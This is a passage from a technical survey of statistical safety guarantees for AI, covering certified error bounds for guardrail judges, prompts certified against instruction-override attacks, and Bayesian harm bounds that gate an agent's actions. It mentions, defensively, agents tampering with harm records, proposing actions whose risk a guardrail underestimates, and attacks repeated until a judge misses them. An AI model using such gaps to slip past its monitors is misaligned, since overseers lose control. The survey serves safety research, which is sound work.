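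Sampling therefore gives weak upper and lower bounds on the rate of rare harms. The upper bound can fall no faster than 3/n, where n is the number of sampled responses, and the lower bound stays at zero until a harmful response appears. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million for a single prompt would take at least three million responses, or 384 million tokens at 128 tokens per response.

### Choosing a model on the test set

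Suppose the developer tests K finished models on the same held-out examples and deploys the one with the fewest violations. The K models form a finite class, so the union bound applies if each model gets a Clopper–Pearson bound with failure probability δ/K. If the chosen model has no violations in n tests, the upper bound on its violation rate is about ln(K/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, this is 6/n for 20 models and 9.9/n for 1,000. Certifying a violation rate of at most one in a million for the best of 1,000 models therefore takes 9.9 million tests without a violation, compared with 3 million for a single model fixed in advance. A developer with enough data can avoid the extra tests by choosing a model on one set of examples and testing only that model on another.

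A dataset labelled as a test set can still give a biased estimate of a model's error if it was used to choose the model. In an example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, someone measures a nearest-neighbour classifier on the test set, dislikes the result, then trains a neural network and measures it on the same set. The network does better, so they keep it, which makes its test error a biased estimate.

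Developers often use the results of one test to shape the next model. Dividing δ by the number of models tested is then not enough in general. As with the research agents of Bertran and colleagues, the union bound has to cover every model the developer might have tested, and the number of such models depends on what the developer learns from each test.

Suppose a developer allows up to 20 tests on the same 10,000 examples. If each test reveals only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass, all the developer learns before building each new model is that the earlier ones failed. There are then at most 20 possible models, and a test with no violations bounds the violation rate at 0.06%. If each test reveals the number of violations, it has 10,001 possible results, so the twentieth model could be any of 10,001^19, and the bound rises to about 1.8%. If the developer sees which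 examples were violations, a single test spoils the set, because the second model could be any of 2^10,000 and the bound is about 50% even with no violations.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of count for AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep whatever scores better on a fixed benchmark. Under the paper's method, REUSE, the agent learns only which modification REUSE accepted, if any. With K candidates per round, C(t − 1, p)Kᵖ possible histories before round t contain p acceptances. Each history determines the next candidates without further use of the benchmark, so every possible comparison is an ordinary test of a fixed pair. REUSE divides the failure probability among all these comparisons, giving round t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)), as in the earlier list of fractional thresholds.

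Sun and colleagues ran 30 searches of 200 rounds on a forest-cover classification task, with 2,000 evaluation examples and up to eight candidates per round. Accepting the best-scoring candidate each round produced about 390 acceptances, 75 of which brought no improvement on a large untouched dataset. REUSE made no such false acceptances, and its final systems improved by 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for accepting the best scorer. Dividing the failure probability equally among the 1,600 comparisons in a run also prevented false acceptances, but the improvement was only 2.35 points. With 10,000 examples, this difference nearly disappeared. The experiments measure accuracy, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work, but the counting argument does not depend on what the score measures.

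### A certificate from the training data

Holding out examples for certification leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when labelled safety data are scarce. Lamb and colleagues therefore use the same examples for both. Their models are judges that classify an exchange of prompt and response as safe or unsafe. The loss is 1 when the judge disagrees with the reference label and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the judge's error rate.

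Each judge starts from a published guardrail model whose weights stay fixed. Training adds an adaptor, which changes each weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W₀, and the P matrices are random but can be regenerated from a stored seed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which all the adapted matrices in a layer share. With u = 1, the layer has one trainable number.

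Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so its smallest adaptor has 32 numbers. After rounding to 2 bits, each number is −s, 0 or s for some scale s, and together they take 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

The base model, the random matrices and the decompression program belong to the decoder, which the developer fixes before seeing the sample, so they add nothing to the description length. The random seed and any choice between configurations do count, although choosing among 22 configurations adds only five bits. The prior weight is a Solomonoff prior relative to this decoder. Writing ℓ for the length of the prefix-free description, the certificate is equivalent to

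kl(R̂(h), R(h)) ≤ ( ℓ ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n,

where kl is the function from the tighter PAC-Bayes bound. The bound on R(h) is the largest value that satisfies this inequality. It holds for all judges in the class at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

The shorter description helps most when there is little data. A prefix-free code lengthens the 80-bit description to 91 bits and the 576-bit one to 592. For a judge that gets 17% of 792 training examples wrong, the certified error is about 36% with the shorter description and 67% with the longer one, at 95% confidence. If the judge made no training errors, the 91-bit description would give a bound of 8.4%, whereas testing the judge on 792 held-out examples and finding no errors would give 0.4%.

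A few dozen two-bit numbers can be enough because the base model can already recognise unsafe text, and the adaptor only adjusts it to a particular set of rules. The certificate's complexity penalty counts only the adaptor, which is valid only if the base model did not depend on the certification sample. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap between that sample and the base model's training data, but their benchmarks are public, so anyone who relies on the certificates has to trust that the guardrails' developers did not train on those benchmarks.

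### Certified and measured error

Lamb and colleagues tested five guardrail models on four benchmarks. The table gives the certified error of each judge with the shared-scale adaptor, followed by its error on separate test data, both in per cent. The sample size n is in brackets.

| Base model | Egida (792) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis 2.0 (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
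| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 36.7 / 16.8 | 25.8 / 15.8 | 18.6 / 17.7 | 17.4 / 16.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.5 / 20.4 | 30.5 / 20.2 | 32.2 / 28.2 | 22.6 / 21.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 36.1 / 17.3 | 29.8 / 14.9 | 22.7 / 13.9 | 17.4 / 16.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.2 / 14.3 | 25.9 / 13.4 | 23.5 / 17.6 | 20.0 / 18.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 36.0 / 15.8 | 26.5 / 14.3 | 17.8 / 15.1 | 16.9 / 16.2 |

On Egida, the certified error is about twice the measured error or more, while on BeaverTails the two differ by less than two percentage points. The size of the base model has little effect on this gap because the bound includes no penalty for it. The best degree of rounding depends on the sample size. Two bits per number gave a lower average bound on the two small benchmarks, but four bits did better on the two large ones, where the extra errors from two-bit rounding outweighed the benefit of using fewer bits.

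Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the label. A developer who sets a threshold on the judge's probabilities needs them to be reliable as well as on the correct side of one half.

A small adaptor also reduces accuracy. Ordinary low-rank adaptation (LoRA) produced descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails and vacuous certificates on every benchmark, but its judges made fewer errors. The certified judges' error rates on BeaverTails were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. On Egida, the error rate of Qwen3Guard 4B doubled from 8.7% to 17.3%, so Lamb and colleagues' description of the loss as generally slight is hard to accept for that benchmark.

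### Comparison with held-out bounds

Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples. Their certificates were tighter when the held-out share was very small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. Held-out bounds became tighter at a share of around 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods never differed by more than three points. Ten per cent of the Egida sample is only about 80 examples, so the certificates only modestly reduce the number of labels needed, even where data are scarcest.

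In the published results, Qwen3Guard 4B with a LoRA adaptor misclassified 17 of Egida's 196 test examples. These examples were not used in training, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. The reported adaptor is the best of six on the test set, so the 0.05 failure probability is divided equally among the six. The resulting bound on the error rate is about 15%, less than half of the 36.1% certified for the small adaptor, and it covers a more accurate judge. It requires 196 extra labels, about a quarter of the number in the training set.

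Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound ignores complexity, giving a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor the same guarantee if their held-out errors are equal. The objection is fair if the goal is to explain why some judges generalise, but for a developer who wants to certify one judge, ignoring complexity is the method's main advantage. The training-data certificate is the better choice when the developer cannot hold out even a few dozen labels, or when the sample is so large that the description length barely loosens the bound.

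### What the judge's certificate covers

The certificate bounds how often the judge disagrees with the labels on exchanges from one distribution. That distribution depends on the generator (the model whose responses the judge checks), its decoding settings, its system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts. Changing any of these shifts the distribution and requires a new certificate, which for a fixed adaptor means running the judge once over a labelled sample from the new distribution. Lamb and colleagues tested only judges with at most 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether equally small adaptors would work in much larger ones.

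Alpaca-7B generated the responses in BeaverTails and Mistral-7B-v0.1 generated those in Aegis, so the certificates for these datasets do not apply to any other model's outputs. OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts, so its certificates cover only prompt classification. Egida's responses come from a mixture of ten open-weight models, and a certificate for the mixture does not carry over to the individual models. If each model supplied a tenth of the responses, a judge with an overall error rate of 36% could be wrong about every response from three of them.

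The distribution may include attacks, as long as future attacks come from the same distribution. Egida consists of attempts to get around models' safety training, and certificates based on it cover further attempts of the same kind in the same proportions.

The certified quantity is the judge's total error rate, not the generator's violation rate. It counts both unsafe outputs that the judge accepts and safe outputs that it flags. When violations are rare, a judge can have a low total error and still miss most or all of them. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe and the judge's error is certified to be at most 5%. A judge that calls every output safe is wrong about only 1% of outputs, so it stays within the limit while missing every unsafe one.

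The share of unsafe outputs that the judge misses is at most its error rate divided by the share of outputs that are unsafe. Here that bound is 5%/1%, or 5, which guarantees nothing because a share cannot exceed 1. To guarantee with this bound that the judge misses at most a tenth of unsafe outputs, the developer would need a certified error of 0.1%, but the lowest error in the table is 16.9%.

### Bounding missed violations

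The judge's miss rate, the probability that it labels an output safe given that the output is unsafe, can be bounded separately. Only unsafe outputs count toward this bound, so their number m replaces n. If the judge misses none of m held-out unsafe outputs, its miss rate is at most about 3/m with 95% confidence. Certifying a miss rate of at most 10% therefore takes 29 unsafe outputs, and certifying 1% takes 299. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, the developer has to label roughly 2,900 outputs to find 29 unsafe ones and 30,000 to find 299.

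This labelling is hard to reduce. Checking only the outputs the judge flagged would never reveal a miss, because a miss is an unsafe output it did not flag. Unsafe outputs written by a red team are easier to collect, but they come from a different distribution, and the bound would apply to that distribution instead.

The training-data certificate can also be restricted to unsafe examples, because the description length does not change. But with the 80-bit adaptor and no misses, certifying a miss rate of 10% takes about 660 unsafe examples instead of 29. A developer also needs a bound on false alarms, and the two bounds have to share δ if both are to hold at once.

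Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, certify missed attacks separately in this way. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model whose system prompt specifies what to block. With many commercial models, developers cannot see the scores behind the answers, so they have no threshold to adjust and can only rewrite the prompt. Jawad and colleagues look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless traffic while missing at most a chosen share α of attacks.

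Their simpler method generates 20 prompts from training data, then calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound on each prompt's miss rate using held-out attacks alone, with a failure probability of δ/20 per bound. Among the prompts with a bound of at most α, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless examples. At their 90% confidence level, an α of 10% requires at least 51 attacks without a miss, and an α of 0.1% would require about 5,300.

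The second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier certificates, so it faces the problem of test-set reuse. It first computes a bound from the training data and uses the held-out attacks only to check whether that bound was conservative enough. If the check fails, the search receives a rounded estimate and uses part of a limited budget; otherwise it receives no further information. The search stops when the budget is gone.

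Jawad and colleagues tried both methods on attacks that try to override a system's instructions, with two judges, two datasets and miss-rate targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. The fixed pool produced a certified prompt in eight of the twelve cases and the adaptive search in all twelve. Every certified prompt met its target on untouched test data. Stricter targets could block more harmless inputs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, on attacks hidden in documents, the adaptive method's prompt let through 86% of harmless inputs at the 30% target and 58% at the 10% target.

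These bounds cover only one attempt per attack. When Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts, prompts from two ordinary optimisers eventually missed about 80% of attacks, while the adaptive method's prompt for the 10% target missed at most 7%. The 7% figure is encouraging, but it was measured on one dataset and the bounds do not guarantee it.

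## Bayesian harm bounds and countable sets of world models

The certificate for a safety judge bounds its average error over a distribution of exchanges. Deciding whether to allow an agent's action requires a bound on the probability that this particular action will cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such bounds by treating theories of the world as the hypotheses. Each theory gives the probability of every possible observation and the probability that a proposed action causes harm in its context. Before each action, a guardrail computes an upper bound on the true probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is above a chosen threshold.

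In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) illustrates the idea with a robot facing two doors. Two theories fit its data equally well. Under the first, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. A robot that picks one theory at random has a 25% chance of killing people, because it may pick the second theory and go left when the first is true. A robot that considers both theories goes right, since neither predicts harm there.

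The guardrail starts with a prior weight P(τ) for each theory τ. Given data D, it multiplies each weight by the probability of D under that theory and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights P(τ | D). A bad prior can make the resulting harm bound false, because the prior also determines which theories the guardrail uses. In the weighted union bound, a bad prior made the bound loose but not false, since the prior only divided δ among the hypotheses.

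### A cautious theory from i.i.d. data

The first result assumes i.i.d. observations and a countable set of theories, no two of which give the same distribution. The set must contain the true theory τ*, and τ* must have positive prior weight. With probability 1, the posterior weight of τ* then tends to 1 as the data accumulate.

For any rival τ, each new observation adds KL(τ*‖τ) on average to the logarithm of the ratio P(τ* | D)/P(τ | D). This is the same divergence that appears in the PAC-Bayes bounds. Suppose an accident happens in 10% of trials under the true theory and in 20% under the rival. The divergence is about 0.037 nats, so 200 trials add 7.3 nats on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 1,500.

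The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its bound. This does not require knowing which theory is true. The table gives an invented example for one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

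Theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 30%. An ordinary Bayesian average over the three theories would give 12.7%.

Let r(τ) be the harm probability under τ, and let τ′ be the theory that maximizes P(τ | D) r(τ). Then P(τ′ | D) r(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | D) r(τ*). Once there is enough data, no theory has a larger posterior weight than τ*, so P(τ′ | D) ≤ P(τ* | D), and therefore r(τ′) ≥ r(τ*). The argument holds for every action and context at once.

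If theory C were true, the bound of 30% would be far too low. This does not contradict the result, which applies only once the true theory has become the most probable one. The result guarantees that this happens from some sample size N onwards but doesn't give N, which depends on the unknown truth and on the sample, so a developer cannot tell whether the bound already holds. Bengio and colleagues note that rates of convergence are available under further assumptions, such as a common upper limit on the variances of the changes in the log ratio.

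### Ville's inequality and data that are not i.i.d.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely i.i.d. In the second result, each theory is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations. The true theory's posterior weight is unlikely to fall very far, but in this setting it may never approach 1, because a rival theory can make identical predictions from some point on.

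Let p₀ be the prior weight of the true theory, let pₜ be its posterior weight after t observations, and let Wₜ = 1/pₜ. Suppose the next observation is z. Let q(z) be its probability under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability over all the theories, using their current posterior weights. Bayes' rule gives pₜ₊₁ = pₜ q(z)/m(z), so W is multiplied by m(z)/q(z). Since the true theory generates the data, z occurs with probability q(z), and the expected value of the next W is

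Σ q(z) · Wₜ m(z)/q(z) = Wₜ Σ m(z) ≤ Wₜ,

where the sums run over all z with q(z) > 0. A quantity like W, which never rises on average whatever has happened so far, is a supermartingale.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale satisfies

Pr( Wₜ ≥ λ at some time t ) ≤ W₀/λ.

Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality with a share whose price is Wₜ. Someone buys it at W₀ and sells it if the price ever reaches λ. The average proceeds are at least λ times the probability of a sale, and they cannot exceed W₀, because the price never rises on average.

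Now set λ = 1/(δp₀). Since W₀ = 1/p₀, the right-hand side is δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, W stays below 1/(δp₀) forever, which means that

pₜ > δp₀ at every time t.

Markov's inequality would give the same bound for one time fixed in advance. Ville's inequality covers all times at once, so the guarantee holds however long the agent runs. The proof needs no union bound over theories because its only bad event is that the true theory loses too much weight. The logarithm of 1/(δp₀) is ln(1/p₀) + ln(1/δ), the same sum that appears in the weighted union bound.

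The limit is nearly the best possible. Suppose there are two theories, and the true one has a prior weight of 0.01. The first observation is 1 with probability 0.05 under the true theory and with certainty under the rival. The two theories agree on everything afterwards. With probability 5%, the first observation is 1, and the true theory's weight drops to about 0.0005 and stays there.

The simplest resulting harm bound is the largest product P(τ | D) r(τ) divided by δp₀. This bound is usually vacuous. With p₀ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the divisor is 0.00005, so the bound exceeds 1 if a theory with a posterior weight of 1% gives the action a 1% chance of harm.

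A better bound uses a set of plausible theories. With theories ranked from largest to smallest posterior weight, the set includes each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. This combined weight never exceeds 1, so the set contains every theory with a posterior weight of at least α. If α is less than δp₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at all times. When it does, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true harm probability, for every action the agent considers.

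The set is always finite but can be large. Each added member multiplies the running total of posterior weight by at least 1/(1 − α). If α is 0.00005 and the leading theory has a posterior weight of 1%, the set can have up to about 92,000 members.

The method also offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the records of harm. Suppose two theories are identical except that H = 1 means harm occurred in the first and harm was recorded in the second. While the recording works, both theories assign the data the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed, and for a small enough α both are probably in the plausible set. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

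### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. In each episode, an agent chooses repeatedly among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a known list of ten random zeros and ones, and a hidden list v* of the same kind determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions at which both lists have a 1, and the actual reward varies around it with a variance of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and favours arms with high expected rewards. High reward conflicts with safety because the bandit explodes, ending the episode, if a reward exceeds a threshold set at roughly the best arm's expected reward.

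The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes per setting. Each blocks an action when the estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit C. The first uses the i.i.d. bound, although its assumptions fail here; the second uses the plausible-set bound; the third averages over the posterior; and the fourth "cheats" by using the true theory.

The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when C was small but many when C was 0.1. Risk accumulates even when the limit on each action is perfect, since 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of an explosion give a 93% chance of at least one. The guardrail that averages over the posterior had no explosions at small C but frequent explosions at larger C, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.

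The plausible-set guardrail's performance depended mostly on α. With α near 1, the set contains little more than the leading theory, and the guardrail rarely blocked anything. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the posterior. The i.i.d. guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

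Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing for α above 0.001. The proven guarantee therefore applies only at the cautious end of the range, where the agent can do very little.

A second test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least.

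### The pessimistic agent

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is overcaution, which can arise when simple theories that fit all the data treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter did for an idealised agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

That agent also has a countable set of world models with positive prior weights. At each step, it selects models in order of posterior weight, largest first, until together they hold more than a share β of the total, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. It hands the decision to the mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe, when the mentor would earn clearly more under a randomly sampled model of the world and of the mentor, or when every policy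 has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Let μ be the true world model, with prior weight w(μ). The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

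1 − (1 − β)/(c w(μ)),

where c is a positive constant that depends on E. The mentor may still cause E, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to.

The proof uses a world model μ_E that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, μ_E and μ predict the same data, so the posterior weight of μ_E stays at c times that of μ. By the same martingale argument, the weight of μ probably never falls far below its prior value. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is therefore always among the models the agent consults, and any policy that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or asks the mentor.

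Nobody has to define the catastrophe or even think of it in advance. The set of world models only has to contain μ_E, which it does if a program can detect E within the computing limits that define the set. The theorem is less demanding than a harm specification in this respect, but it protects only against events that have never happened before, so it does not cover a second occurrence of E.

### From almost every theory to every theory

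Both safety arguments based on martingales require the true theory to have positive prior weight, and at most countably many theories in an uncountable set can have positive weight. If the true theory's prior weight is zero, Ville's inequality guarantees only that its posterior weight is at least zero.

The i.i.d. result uses countability in a different way. It rests on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. By this theorem, if we draw a theory at random from the prior and then draw i.i.d. data from that theory, the posterior converges to it with probability 1. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof.

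The posterior probability of any fixed set of theories lies between 0 and 1, and each new observation leaves it unchanged on average, so it converges. With infinitely many observations, we can learn how often every kind of event occurs, by the law of large numbers. This identifies the theory, because no two theories share a distribution. The limit is therefore 1 if the set contains the theory we drew from the prior and 0 otherwise. Most of Miller's proof establishes that a measurable function can recover the theory from the data.

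Doob's theorem guarantees convergence for all theories except some whose total prior probability is zero. In a countable set, a theory with positive prior weight cannot be an exception, because it alone would make that probability positive. Convergence is therefore guaranteed for every theory with positive weight. This argument fails for an uncountable set in which every theory has probability zero, because any particular theory, including the true one, could be an exception.

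Critics of Doob's theorem point to a prior that puts all its weight on one theory. The theorem still applies, but the posterior is wrong whenever any other theory is true. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior keeps such exceptions rare. For a countable union of finite-dimensional families, a prior density that is positive everywhere limits the exceptions to a set of zero volume. Miller concedes that this does not settle whether a particular theory is an exception, and that there can be very many exceptions when the theories have infinitely many parameters.

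*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) gives an example in which Bayesian learning fails when one particular theory is true. A parameter θ lies between 1 and 2, with a uniform prior. If θ is 1, observations are uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. When the true value is θ = 1, every observation is below 1. For any other θ, the probability density of n such observations is (θ/2)ⁿ, which is largest when θ is near 2, so the posterior converges to 2 instead of 1. Theories near θ = 2 predict the observations almost perfectly, but if the probability of harm depends on θ, a guardrail would keep using the wrong probability.

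Giving the true theory a positive prior weight solves the problem. If θ = 1 has a prior weight of 0.01 and the remaining 0.99 is spread uniformly, the posterior weight of θ = 1 after 10,000 observations is 0.98.

### Priors that lead to the wrong answer

In Schwartz's example, the posterior goes wrong at one point. Freedman's 1963 paper *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* had shown that much worse is possible when observations can take infinitely many values. If the number of possible values is finite, the posterior converges to the truth whenever the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. This condition is not enough when there are infinitely many values. For any true distribution that gives positive probability to infinitely many values, and any false distribution, some prior meets the condition but has a posterior that almost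 surely converges to the false distribution.

The tail of the distribution causes these failures. A finite sample contains only finitely many values, but the posterior also covers the unseen ones, and a prior with strong enough assumptions about those can outweigh the evidence from the sample. In 1965 Freedman showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense. The pairs of prior and truth for which the posterior converges correctly form a set of the first category, which is topologically negligible.

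Many Bayesians answered that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, therefore looked at priors that practising statisticians had proposed. One, for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of measurement errors whose shape is unknown, combines a normal prior for the centre with a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to choose a distribution at random, for the shape. When they built the Dirichlet prior around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, they found an error distribution with three peaks for which the estimate does not converge. In large samples, it is close to some γ about half the time and to −γ the other half, although the true centre is 0 and the ordinary mean and median both converge to it.

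The failure arises because the posterior behaves almost as if the errors had a Cauchy distribution. In a simplified case, each error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. A Cauchy distribution fits such data best when centred at √3 or −√3 (about ±1.73), rather than at 0. As the sample grows, small imbalances between the numbers of +2 and −2 errors determine which of these centres dominates.

Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that a prior whose posterior converges to the truth for every distribution on the whole numbers can lose this property when mixed with a point weight on a single distribution. The posterior still converges correctly if the point weight is on the true distribution, as in Schwartz's example, but a point weight elsewhere can draw it away from the truth. Countable mixtures of well-behaved priors can also fail. Structural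 risk minimisation can combine countably many well-behaved classes without this problem because its guarantee comes from observed errors, not posterior weights.

Diaconis and Freedman do not reject Bayesian methods, but they warn that in problems with many parameters the prior can overwhelm the data, however much there is. In smooth problems with few parameters, they expect the details of the prior to matter little once there is enough data. They advise statisticians to invent data sets, compute the posterior for each, and revise the prior if the answers look unreasonable.

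### Neighbourhoods instead of single theories

For uncountable sets, theorists require only that the posterior concentrate on theories close to the true theory τ*, rather than on τ* itself. Schwartz proved that the posterior concentrates on a neighbourhood of τ* under two conditions. First, for every ε > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of theories τ with KL(τ*‖τ) < ε. Second, there must be a statistical test that distinguishes τ* from all theories outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that shrink to zero uniformly.

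The proof compares two averages of the likelihood, each relative to the likelihood under the true theory. The second condition makes the average over theories outside the neighbourhood shrink exponentially, at some rate s. The first condition keeps the average over nearby theories above exp(−nε) once n is large. Choosing ε smaller than s makes the ratio of the first average to the second go to zero, so the posterior probability of everything outside the neighbourhood also goes to zero. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes the advance over Doob's theorem as a guarantee at every point that meets the conditions, with no unidentified exceptions.

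Freedman's misleading priors also give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, but distributions are close in that sense if they give similar probabilities to ordinary events. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is much more sensitive to the tails, where those priors are biased.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a rate of convergence for smooth families with finitely many parameters. If the prior density is smooth and positive around the true parameter θ*, the posterior after t observations is approximately normal. With a single parameter, its variance is 1/(t·I(θ*)), where I(θ*) is the Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of one observation changes as the parameter changes. For an accident rate of 10%, the Fisher information is 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 11. After 10,000 trials, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.003, so about 95% of its weight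 lies between rates of roughly 9.4% and 10.6% if the sample is typical.

Neither theorem bounds harm by itself. A theory can be close to the truth in its predictions about observations and still give a very different probability of harm, as θ = 2 did. A guardrail based on neighbourhoods would also have to assume that similar theories give similar probabilities of harm. This assumption is unnecessary with a countable set and i.i.d. data, because the posterior concentrates on the true theory itself.

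### If the true theory is missing

The harm bounds can fail if the prior excludes the truth. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior split equally between a coin biased towards heads and one with the opposite bias. Suppose the two biased coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, and that heads means harm. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first coin's posterior weight to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so one weight is around 10^17 times the other.

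The posterior thus puts almost all its mass on one false theory, and it switches between the two infinitely often. About half the time, that theory is the 40% coin. The i.i.d. bound and, for any reasonable α, the plausible-set bound are then both 40%, while the true probability of harm is 50%.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a modified convergence result still holds. If the true theory is not in the set, the posterior concentrates on the theories in the set that diverge least from it. In the coin example, however, both theories are equally close to the truth, so the modified result holds from the start and does not correct the bound. The closest theory in the set may predict the observations well but still predict harm poorly.

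The other reply is to make the set so large that it almost certainly contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter suggest all world models whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. This set is countable, and they regard it as large enough that assuming it contains the truth is innocuous. In the post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio likewise assumes a "sufficiently broad prior". A broader set makes the assumption much more plausible but leaves less weight for each theory.

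### How small the true theory's weight may be

If the weights come from description lengths, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior weight of about 10^(−301). For δ = 0.05, α must then be below about 5 × 10^(−303), and the plausible set will include almost any alarming theory that the data have not flatly contradicted. The weighted union bound uses the logarithm of the weight, so the same 1,000 bits add only 693 to the numerator, and a larger sample can compensate. More observations do not change the required α, which depends on the weight itself.

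Nobody knows the weight of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. A developer who chooses α in effect assumes that the true theory has a description no longer than some limit. With i.i.d. data, a small weight only delays when the bound begins to hold, but the developer does not know how long the delay will be.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the small weight is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor can control the agent for an initial period and the posterior at the end of that period can serve as the new prior. By then the data may have ruled out most other models, leaving the true model with a large weight.

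This works against rival models that make different predictions while the mentor is in charge, but it does not help with the constant c in the theorem. Since μ_E agrees with μ until the catastrophe happens, the initial period does not change the ratio of their weights. If describing the catastrophe adds 100 bits to the description of the world, c is about 10^(−30). Even with w(μ) close to 1, the agent would then have to consult models covering all but about 4 × 10^(−32) of the posterior to have a 95% guarantee.

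### Computing the posterior

Even if the true theory is in the set with a reasonable weight, the guardrail still has to compute the posterior. The exploding bandit experiment had only 1,024 theories, few enough to calculate each weight exactly. But the number of theories grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions. The guardrail needs to draw theories in proportion to their posterior weights and average over them, and Bengio describes both operations as intractable in general. The standard approximation, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the theories in small random steps. If good theories form small clusters far apart, it can take an impractically long time to move between clusters.

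Bengio proposes training a neural network to generate theories. If the clusters found so far form a pattern, the network may be able to predict where others are without a step-by-step search. In the later post, Bengio stresses that such estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, without requiring unlimited data, so more powerful computers would make the guardrail safer. Cohen and Hutter accept intractability in exchange for their guarantee and expect their agent to benefit from any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning.

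The theorems cover the exact posterior, not a network's estimate of it. If the network's estimate of the true theory's weight were always at least a tenth of the correct value, dividing α by ten would restore the guarantee. But a network that has missed a whole cluster of theories may give the true one almost no weight, and its output would not show the omission.

The search for a cautious theory adds to the difficulty because it has to run before every action. Bengio and colleagues expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. A complete theory of the world may also be too large to handle, so they hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about how a plan could go wrong. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to prevent the agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

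## What a bound on the average violation rate leaves open

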